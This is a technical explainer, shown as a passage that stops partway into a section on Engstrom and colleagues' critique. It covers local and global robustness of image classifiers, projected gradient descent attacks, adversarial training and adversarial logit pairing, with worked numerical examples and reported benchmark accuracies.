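# Local and global robustness of adversarial training and logit pairing

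## Adversarial examples and the two meanings of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. The subject grew out of image recognition. A neural network that classifies clean photographs accurately can go wrong after a change to the pixels that no human would notice, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green once a single pixel turns green.

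Adversarial training and logit pairing both train an image classifier to withstand such changes. In adversarial training, the training program repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the network and trains it on them. Logit pairing penalizes differences between the network's raw outputs for two images, such as a photograph and its adversarial version.

A classifier can be called "robust" in two senses. Local robustness concerns one picture and the small changes an attacker could make to it, while global robustness concerns every input the classifier could ever receive. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) points out that most proof methods deal with local robustness. A local result leaves the rest of the input space unexamined.

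### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function whose input is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the classifier's label is the class with the largest logit.

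The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z₁, …, z_K are the logits for K classes, class i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an example. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss is about 0.41. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Here it is 1, and any positive margin means that the network labels the example correctly.

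Doubling all the logits, to 4, 2 and 0, raises the probability of the true class to 0.87 and lowers the loss to 0.14, but the label stays the same. Doubling the logits on every input would change no labels, so it would not move the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the largest logit. Any defence that works on logits has to move this boundary to be useful, and a change in the size of the logits does not by itself show that it has.

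### What an attacker may do

A classifier shouldn't keep its label under every change, since enough changes turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A robustness claim therefore has to limit the changes an attacker can make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define this limit as a set of allowed perturbations around each image, chosen so that the perturbed images look alike to a person.

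The usual limit on an attacker's changes is a distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ0 count, which fits the traffic light example, is the number of values that differ. All inputs within distance epsilon (ε) of a given image form its epsilon-ball, whose shape and size depend on the norm. For example, a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so an attacker who may change each of them by 0.1 can move the image an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A claim of robustness "at 0.1" is therefore meaningless without the norm. A small epsilon-ball also leaves out some changes that preserve an image's meaning. A slight rotation or change in brightness can alter thousands of pixel values by large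 amounts, and Mądry and colleagues listed richer notions of similarity as future work.

The limit also includes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but may train a substitute network and try the images that fool it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Alternatively, the attacker may send chosen images to the target and look only at its answers. A defence that reports only black-box results can look much better than it is. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy above 89% against their strongest white-box attacks and above 95% against transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 46% and 64%.

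An attack can also be untargeted, succeeding with any wrong label, or targeted, succeeding only with a particular one. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that the distinction matters because a designer may tolerate a network that mistakes an altered dog for a cat but not one that mistakes it for a truck. Resistance to attacks that target one wrong class is a weaker property than resistance to untargeted attacks, because an attack could still make the network give any other wrong label.

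### Projected gradient descent

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and searches the epsilon-ball for the input with the highest loss. The simplest white-box method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves each pixel by the full epsilon in the direction that increases the loss.

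Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects its course after each one. Under the ℓ∞ norm it runs as follows.

1. Take an image x with true label y and add a random change that stays inside the epsilon-ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball: any pixel that has moved more than epsilon from its original value goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back into the valid range.
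5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and check whether the label is now wrong.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection,

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇L(θ, x_t, y) ).

A pixel that starts at 0.50, with epsilon 0.03 and step size 0.01, can reach 0.53 in three steps. A fourth step in the same direction takes it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. For other norms, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general form, which replaces the sign with the steepest direction of unit length in the chosen norm and projects onto that norm's ball. A targeted version lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants.

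The loss inside the ball has many separate peaks, and a single run of PGD climbs only one of them. Attackers therefore use random restarts, running the attack from several random starting points and counting it as a success if any run changes the label. How much this helps is partly an open question. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

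Later measurements suggest that conjecture was somewhat too optimistic. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack was lengthened to 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator reduced it to 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. He used only 1,000 test images, but the drop is larger than the resulting sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. The drop is plausibly due to the restarts, which, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), let an attack explore more of the ball and help most against models trained for robustness. Restarts also help against newer networks. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random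 starts per image raised PGD's success rate on all four data sets, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

A successful PGD attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but if PGD fails, the ball may still contain an adversarial example that no run has found.

### Local robustness and robust accuracy

Write F(x) for the label that a classifier gives to input x. The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius epsilon, if

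F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

This definition has been stable for years. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early program for proving properties of ReLU networks, uses it for the ℓ∞ norm, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the same definition for any ℓp norm.

Local robustness requires a constant label, but that label can be wrong. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separates three conditions that often go by the same name. The first requires the classifier to give the altered input the same label it gives the original, as in the formula above. The second requires it to give the altered input the original's true label. The third, in principle the most demanding, requires it to give the altered input that input's own true label, which can differ from the original's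 if the ball reaches into another real category. In practice, nobody has true labels for all the points of a ball. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of local robustness uses the original's true label. The choice matters because, under the first condition, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything is locally robust at every point.

The radius within which the label holds differs from input to input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call it the maximal safe radius, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. A proof of robustness at some radius gives a lower bound on it, and an adversarial example gives an upper bound. *Reluplex* includes a small demonstration on five arbitrarily chosen inputs to a network that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. At one input, the program found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025. At another, it proved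 that none existed within 0.1.

Robust accuracy turns such verdicts into a score for the whole classifier. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly throughout their epsilon-balls. If inputs x with true labels y come from a data distribution D, the quantity that a test set estimates is

robust accuracy = the probability, over (x, y) drawn from D, that F(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

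Li and colleagues split the complement of robust accuracy into two parts. The classification risk is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary risk is the share that it gets right but that lie within epsilon of the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 350 of those 900 lie within epsilon of the boundary. The classification risk is 10%, the boundary risk is 35% and the robust accuracy is 55%. An attack such as PGD will find some of the 350 and miss others, so accuracy under attack will be 55% or higher, which makes it an upper bound on robust accuracy.

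Each term in this average is a local property of one image. The average supports the statistical conclusion that a new image from the same distribution has about the same chance of being correctly classified throughout its ball. It doesn't support conclusions about a particular unseen image or about images from elsewhere. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen add that a designer cannot practically close this gap by checking more images, because the input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover. For MNIST, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 occupies at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space of all 784-pixel images, so the balls around 10,000 test digits together fill less than one part in 10⁵⁴³. Volume exaggerates the problem, since nearly all of that space is meaningless noise. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more modest practical goal, which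 is to know the network's robustness in all the relevant balls, though most verifiers check them one at a time.

### Rival definitions of global robustness

Global robustness has no settled definition. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 400 papers in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* and found that the term's meaning varies from study to study. A classifier can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another.

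**Strict global robustness** is the direct extension of the local definition. No two inputs within epsilon of each other, anywhere in the input space, may have different labels:

F(x) = F(x′) for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses this as its main definition and shows, by the argument below, that no useful classifier meets it.

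*Reluplex* uses **a bound on output change**, which requires nearly the same scores rather than the same label. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) required that if two inputs in a region lie within epsilon of each other, each of their class scores must differ by less than a tolerance τ. They made the change so that a single query could cover infinitely many points, and so that inputs near the boundary could have different labels without breaking the condition, as long as their scores did not jump. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still uses a definition with these two parameters as its representative case, over a box that sets lower and upper limits for each input.

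A toy network in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) shows how the local and global bounds can differ. It has two inputs a and b between −1 and 1, two hidden units ReLU(a + 0.5b) and ReLU(−0.5a + b), and one output, the ReLU of their difference. Around the point (0, 0), changes of up to 0.1 in each input can raise the output from 0 to at most 0.125. In another region, both hidden units are active and the output equals 1.5a − 0.5b, so the same changes can shift it by 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. Measuring only at the origin would therefore underestimate the network's worst-case sensitivity by more than a third.

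The definition has a serious weakness for classifiers because two inputs can have almost equal scores but different labels, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, and also Izza and Marques-Silva, point out. The tolerance τ also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing the weights and constants of the last layer by ten reduces every change in score to a tenth of its size without changing any label. A small τ is therefore informative only relative to the size of the logit margins. If no logit can change by more than τ, a margin can shrink by at most 2τ, so every input with a margin above 2τ is guaranteed to keep its label throughout its epsilon-ball.

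**Global robustness with abstention** is still defined in terms of labels, but the classifier can also output "no answer". In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) require any two inputs within epsilon of each other to get the same label, unless one or both get no answer. Any two regions with different labels are therefore separated by a strip at least epsilon wide in which the classifier gives no answer. A classifier that never answers meets this condition, so the definition is meaningful only together with the share of real inputs that get a correct answer.

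**Confidence-based versions** are closely related. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require a constant label only for inputs whose logit margin reaches some threshold, and they look for the smallest threshold at which this holds. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) likewise does not count low-confidence inputs near the boundary as counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues noticed that "confident inputs keep their label" can mean two things. In the asymmetric reading, no small change may turn a confident answer into a different one, even one with low confidence. The symmetric reading forbids only pairs of nearby inputs that get different labels, both with high confidence. They introduced the symmetric version because the asymmetric one failed even for networks that seemed secure. If a system treats every low-confidence output as "no answer", the symmetric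 condition is the same as the one that Leino and colleagues impose.

**Statistics of local robustness** form the last family. Li and colleagues estimate the probability that a random input from a chosen distribution has an adversarial example nearby, and call a network globally robust if that probability is low. They also allow a relaxed test that tolerates a small share of failures within each ball. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many pixels an image has, as long as each local check is correct. But Wang, Huang and Zhu object that samples and data sets give no deterministic guarantee, because the worst input may not be among them. For a digit classifier and an attack that blackens a 3 × 3 square in the middle of the image, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen computed the exact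 margin above which no "2" becomes a "3". Estimates from sampled images put the margin at a third of its true value, so relying on them would have meant treating many vulnerable inputs as safe.

Robust accuracy belongs to this statistical family. Calling it global changes its name and leaves it an average of local properties.

The definitions that cover all pairs of inputs are harder to verify. A local check fixes one input and varies the other, whereas a global check varies both. *Reluplex* did the global check by running two copies of the network side by side. In 2017 it could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness for networks with only a few dozen. Athavale and colleagues have since verified confidence-based versions on networks with layers 500 units wide and up to 561 inputs, compared with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. The earlier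 method for that property handled at most 15 units.

### Why no useful classifier is strictly globally robust

Strict global robustness fails for any classifier that gives at least two different labels, regardless of its training or architecture. Let a and b be inputs with different labels, and suppose the straight line between them stays inside the input space, as it does in the box of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

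If we walk from a to b in N equal steps, where N is a whole number larger than ‖b − a‖ / ε, each step has length ‖b − a‖ / N, which is less than ε. Since a and b have different labels, the two ends of at least one step must also have different labels, which breaks the strict condition. This is true for any positive ε, so making ε smaller does not help.

The property also fails in a curved or irregular input space if the space is connected (in one piece). The points reachable from a in steps shorter than epsilon form a set that is both open and closed within the space, and in a connected space such a set contains every point, including b. Digital images have discrete pixel values, but Izza and Marques-Silva note that the negative result still holds when epsilon is at least as large as the jump between values. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for example, one can get from image a to image b by changing each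 pixel one grey level at a time.

The result looks less alarming if we consider a slow fade from a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a dog. Some frame has to be the last one classified as "cat", and the next frame differs from it imperceptibly. This switch is not a fault of the classifier. A defence can influence where in the fade the switch happens and whether real photographs come near it.

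Izza and Marques-Silva draw harsher conclusions from the same argument. They correctly infer that every non-constant classifier has points where it is not locally robust, but they also conclude that robustness certification is futile and that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so". This goes too far, because a proof that the label is constant within 0.1 of one photograph remains true however the classifier behaves at its decision boundary. Their argument does refute the claim that a set of such proofs shows the classifier is robust on all inputs.

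### Two ways out

A classifier can regain global robustness by abstaining near its decision boundary. Any path between inputs with different labels then crosses a region where the classifier gives no answer, and if that region is wide enough, no single small step leads from one label to another. Leino and colleagues show that it is enough to answer only where the underlying classifier is locally robust with radius ε/2. If two such inputs with different labels lay within ε of each other, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both and would need both labels, which is impossible. Their networks certify local robustness as part of the prediction. However, the classifier gives no answer on some inputs, and an attacker can exploit this by moving an image that it would have classified correctly into the region where it abstains. Whether that is harmless depends on what happens next, for instance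 whether a person reviews the case.

The other way is to restrict the claim to realistic inputs. A fade from cat to dog passes through double exposures that no camera would produce by accident. If realistic cats and realistic dogs form separate groups more than epsilon apart, a classifier can switch labels in the empty space between them. The strength of the claim depends on which inputs must be realistic. If both members of a pair must be, the condition doesn't cover attacks that produce unrealistic pictures, as most adversarial noise does. If only the starting picture must be realistic and the attacker can choose any point in its epsilon-ball, the condition amounts to local robustness at every realistic input, which is what most people would want from a defence. Robust accuracy estimates how often local robustness holds.

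It is hard to define which inputs are realistic. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen observe that a formal description generally does not exist, so their own definition also covers noise. Li and colleagues propose describing realistic inputs with a probabilistic program, a generative model that produces new examples of each class. Their guarantee then holds for the images the program tends to produce, and it applies to real images only as far as the program's images resemble them. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a distribution makes some inputs unlikely but rules none out, and that anyone who infers it from training data has seen a negligible fraction of the input space. This objection is strongest when the inputs come from attackers, who have no reason to draw them from the distribution.

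### A classifier with one feature

Izza and Marques-Silva give an example small enough to check by hand. The input is a single number x. There are five training points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. Standard software fits a linear classifier that answers 1 when

0.93198992·x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0,

and 0 otherwise. The boundary is at x = 0.64735516 / 0.93198992, or about 0.6946. All five training points are on the correct side, so ordinary accuracy is 100%. The table adds the results for epsilon 0.1.

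| Training point | Class | Distance to boundary | Locally robust at epsilon 0.1 | Answer when abstaining within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6946 | yes | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 | yes | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 | yes | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 | no | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3054 | yes | 1 |

Four of the five points are locally robust, so robust accuracy on this set is 80%. PGD finds the exception, x = 0.7, in one step. The loss for class 1 rises as x falls, so a step of 0.025 moves the input to 0.675 and changes the label to 0. The attack on x = 0.4 moves right and stops at the edge of the ball, 0.5, with the label unchanged.

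The classifier fails strict global robustness because the inputs 0.69 and 0.70 are 0.01 apart but have different labels. It satisfies the bound on output change with a tolerance of 0.1, because its score moves by at most 0.0932 when x moves by 0.1. Meeting this bound does not protect the point at 0.7 from a change of label.

Now suppose the classifier abstains whenever x is within 0.05 of the boundary, that is, from about 0.6446 to 0.7446. Any input that gets the answer 0 is then more than 0.1 away from any input that gets the answer 1, so the classifier has global robustness with abstention at epsilon 0.1. However, it also abstains on 0.7, a training example of class 1, so correct answers drop from five to four. An input of 0.75 still gets the answer 1, and an attacker who shifts it to 0.65 can make the classifier abstain but cannot make it answer 0. The stronger, asymmetric condition would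 require every answered input to be 0.1 or more from the boundary, so the abstention region would have to be twice as wide.

Better training can fix the failure at 0.7, but no training can fix the failure of the strict condition. With the boundary at 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, every training point is at least 0.15 away from it. All five are then locally robust at epsilon 0.1, and a classifier that abstains within 0.05 of the boundary classifies all of them. Strict global robustness still fails, now for pairs such as 0.549 and 0.551.

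Adversarial training and logit pairing both try to improve training by changing the classifier's weights so that the decision boundary moves away from the data. In their usual form, the classifier still gives an answer for every input. Do the two defences provide local robustness at the images used for testing, local robustness at most images of the same kind, or a condition that holds across the whole input space?

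## What adversarial training and logit pairing ask of a network

Training a network means choosing weights that minimise the training objective, which depends on the network's outputs at certain inputs. A defence acts on the network directly only at those inputs, so any protection at other inputs has to come from generalisation.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by an allowed change. With D for the data distribution and δ for the change, the problem is to find weights θ that minimise

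ρ(θ) = the average, over (x, y) drawn from D, of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the min-max problem, the inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD is meant to solve, and the outer minimisation is the training of the network.

A small value of ρ implies high robust accuracy. If the worst-case loss in an image's epsilon-ball is below ln 2, about 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half throughout the ball, so the network classifies every point in it correctly. If ρ is 0.07, at most about 10% of images can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.07. Robust accuracy is then at least about 90%.

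This reasoning requires the true maximum in each ball, but PGD may find only a lower value. Even with the true maximum, ρ, like robust accuracy, is an average of local quantities.

### The training loop

Adversarial training approximates the min-max problem by alternating between an attack and an update of the weights.

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD from a random start in each image's epsilon-ball.
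3. Replace every image with the altered version that PGD returns.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and change the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated network.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst point in each ball moves when the weights change. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies this, because to a first approximation the movement of the worst point doesn't affect the maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. But if PGD misses the worst point, the update lowers the loss at a different point, and the true maximum can stay high.

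Adversarial training on MNIST used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 within a ball of radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it used 7 steps of size 2/255 within a ball of radius 8/255. One random start per image was enough, because each image gets a new start every time it comes up in training.

Running the attack during training takes a lot of computation. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, count N + 1 forward and backward passes through the network for an attack of N steps, compared with one in ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 settings above therefore need about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

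The objective is also hard for a small network to satisfy. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify clean images accurately. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, at every point of every ball. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below that, it can't do better than ignoring the image.

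### Keeping clean images in the objective

Older forms of adversarial training included clean images. Summers and Dinneen write out the version that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, in which x′ is the adversarial version of x:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y), usually with α = 0.5.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied a version of this to ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions generated by a single-step attack and gave those a weight of 0.3, so clean images made up 77% of the objective. At epsilon 16/255, training raised accuracy against that attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. After training, accuracy against a multi-step attack was 1.5%.

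Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, combined the mixture with PGD. Their objective, which they call mixed-minibatch PGD, adds the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss:

the average, over (x, y), of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) + L(θ, x, y) ].

They reported that this worked better than solving the min-max problem literally and helped preserve accuracy on clean images. They also used it as their starting point for logit pairing.

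### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training teaches a network that a picture of a cat and its altered version both belong to the class "cat". Nothing in the objective links the altered version to that particular picture rather than to any other picture of a cat. Kannan and colleagues wanted to add this link, hoping that the network would rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears, and ignore the attacker's noise.

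For a batch of m images x_i with adversarial versions x̃_i, and with f for the function from images to logits, ALP minimises

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖f(x_i) − f(x̃_i)‖².

J is the adversarial training loss, which in Kannan and colleagues' main version covers both clean and adversarial images. The number λ sets the strength of the pairing penalty, and some implementations include a factor of ½. Kannan and colleagues used λ = 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, values above 2 gave no benefit over adversarial training alone. The penalty adds little computation to mixed training, which already computes both sets of logits.

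The penalty compares logits rather than probabilities. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (5, 2, 1) give identical probabilities, but their squared difference is 3. Virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for learning from unlabelled images, compares probabilities and would count this pair as equal. Kannan and colleagues tried virtual adversarial training on MNIST and found that ALP did consistently better. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) left ALP out of its experiments because a related method, TRADES, had already outperformed it.

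### A worked example

Suppose a three-class network gives the following outputs for a training image and for the altered version that PGD finds. The true class is listed first.

| | Clean image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 0) |
| Probabilities | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.259, 0.705, 0.035 |
| Logit margin | 3 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.07 | 1.35 |

The network labels the clean image correctly and the adversarial image incorrectly. Pure adversarial training uses only the loss of 1.35. Mixed training adds the clean loss, for a total of about 1.4. The squared logit difference is

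(4 − 2)² + (1 − 3)² + (0 − 0)² = 8,

so ALP with λ = 0.5 adds another 4.

Summers and Dinneen worked out which way the pairing penalty pushes each logit. On the adversarial image, it raises the true class's logit from 2 and lowers the wrong class's logit from 3, as the cross-entropy loss already does. On the clean image, it lowers the true class's logit from 4 and raises the wrong class's logit from 1. This second effect is new, and it means that ALP makes the network less confident about clean images.

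If both sets of logits move to their midpoint, (3, 2, 0), the penalty is zero and both images get the correct label with a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.35 each. The penalty would also be zero if both sets were (2, 3, 0), which gives both images the wrong label, so the cross-entropy terms are needed to push the network toward the correct one. Shrinking the logits also reduces the penalty. Dividing them all by ten lowers it from 8 to 0.08 but leaves the adversarial image misclassified.

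A small enough penalty guarantees that the network labels the altered image correctly, because the margin between two classes can change by at most √2 times the distance between the two sets of logits. With a clean margin of 3, a squared difference below 4.5 is small enough. With a squared difference of 8, the margin can fall by as much as √2 × √8 = 4, as it does here.

That guarantee covers only one altered image. Another point in the same ball may have logits much further from the clean ones. Even when PGD works well, it may miss that point, because it searches for a high loss rather than a large difference in logits.

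### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues introduced CLP as a control experiment. They wanted to know how much of ALP's effect came from the pairing penalty itself and how much from pairing each image with its own adversarial version. CLP therefore uses no adversarial examples. It splits a batch of m clean images into two halves and pairs them at random:

J_clean + λ · (2/m) · Σ ‖f(x_i) − f(x_(i+m/2))‖², with i running from 1 to m/2.

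Most pairs contain images from different classes, so the penalty often conflicts with correct classification. If an image from the first class has logits (4, 1, 0) and one from the second class has logits (1, 4, 0), both are classified correctly, but the penalty is 9 + 9 = 18. The penalty is guaranteed to be zero only if the network gives every image the same logits, which the cross-entropy loss prevents.

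To their surprise, CLP scored well against PGD on MNIST and SVHN. They suspected that it worked by making the logits smaller and the network less confident, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly. They called this logit squeezing. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give its objective for n images as

Σ L(θ, x_i, y_i) + λ · (1/n) · Σ ‖f(x_i)‖.

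Under the ℓ2 norm, the logits (4, 1, 0) contribute √17, or about 4.1. The penalty would be the same for (1, 4, 0) and doesn't depend on which class is correct.

CLP and logit squeezing are attractive because they add little computation to ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues estimated that adversarial training with k attack steps takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training, and their ImageNet runs took about six days on more than 50 graphics cards. The extra computation for CLP or squeezing depends only on the number of logits. Kannan and colleagues hoped that defences requiring so little extra computation would be adopted more widely.

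Their best results with the low-compute methods also relied on adding random Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%, so the penalties do not fully account for the scores. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, later used stronger attacks to reduce the accuracy of both methods on MNIST to 5% or less.

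### Which inputs the objectives constrain

| Method | Quantity that training reduces, besides any clean loss | Inputs involved |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Loss on the altered image | One point that PGD finds in the ball around each training image, renewed on every pass through the data |
| ALP | Loss on the altered image, and its difference in logits from the original | The same points, each paired with its training image |
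| CLP | Difference in logits between two random images | Unrelated pairs of training images, with noise |
| Logit squeezing | Size of the logits | Training images, with noise |

None of these quantities covers all inputs. Global robustness concerns pairs of inputs within epsilon of each other, whereas the images CLP pairs are usually far apart and ought to get different labels. Squeezing constrains only the scale of the outputs. One definition of global robustness bounds how much the output can change. ALP comes closest to this bound, but applies it as an average over a finite set of pairs.

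Changing the weights to reduce the loss at one point also changes the network's behaviour elsewhere, so a defence could have effects far from the training images. Kannan and colleagues expected such effects. They argued that training with cross-entropy on clean images leaves a network's behaviour undefined away from realistic images. Adversarial training adds the assumption that small changes in any direction preserve the class. In their view, this forces the network towards functions with "sensible behavior over a much larger region".

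The region is certainly larger than the training images alone, since each isolated point becomes a ball. For the rest of the input space, the claim is an untested hypothesis, because their experiments measured accuracy on test images under attacks with a fixed limit. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that networks trained with a fixed epsilon became robust only to perturbations of that size, so they drew a random epsilon for each image. They trained with single-step attacks, so the result may not hold for PGD, but it shows that robustness to one perturbation size can fail to extend to others, even within a small neighbourhood.

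The strength of the training attack also affects how much of the ball is protected. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ALP networks on ImageNet with PGD attacks of 10 and 30 steps. Against a 10-step test attack, their accuracies were almost the same, at 47.3% for 10-step training and 48.8% for 30-step training. Against a 2,000-step attack, they were 3.3% and 23.0%. Training with 10 steps evidently protected the points that a 10-step attack reaches but left others in the same balls exposed. Networks trained only on adversarial images lost just 2.4 percentage points when the training attack was cut from 30 steps to 10.

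### What Kannan and colleagues claimed

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported the following accuracies under white-box attacks. The limits on the attacks matter as much as the accuracies.

| Data set | Strongest attack settings | Mixed training | ALP | Cheap alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Epsilon 16/255, targeted, at most 10 steps | 3.9% | 27.9% | not reported |
| MNIST | Epsilon 0.3, 40 steps, one random start | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
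| SVHN | Epsilon 12/255, 10 steps | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (CLP) |

The ImageNet result attracted the most attention because earlier defences had scored no more than 1.5% on that dataset. It is the lowest accuracy across eight attacks, some aimed at a random class and others at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Accuracy on unmodified images was 72%. A second architecture, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% with ALP.

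The gains on the smaller data sets were only 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points. The MNIST baseline of 93.2% matches the figure that Mądry and colleagues had published for a network trained only on adversarial images, so that row may not measure mixed training. That network's accuracy fell to 89.3% when they used 100 steps and 20 restarts. The drop is larger than the improvement credited to ALP, so the comparison at 40 steps is weak evidence of which network has the higher robust accuracy.

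Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that the true robustness matched their measurements, and that new attacks might defeat the defence. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, soon attacked a released ImageNet model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. They also found that the training objective departs from the min-max problem in two ways.

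### The cost of minimising loss on clean images

In the min-max problem, the network trains only on inputs the attacker has chosen. ALP also minimises the loss on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues argued that including the clean loss fundamentally changes the objective.

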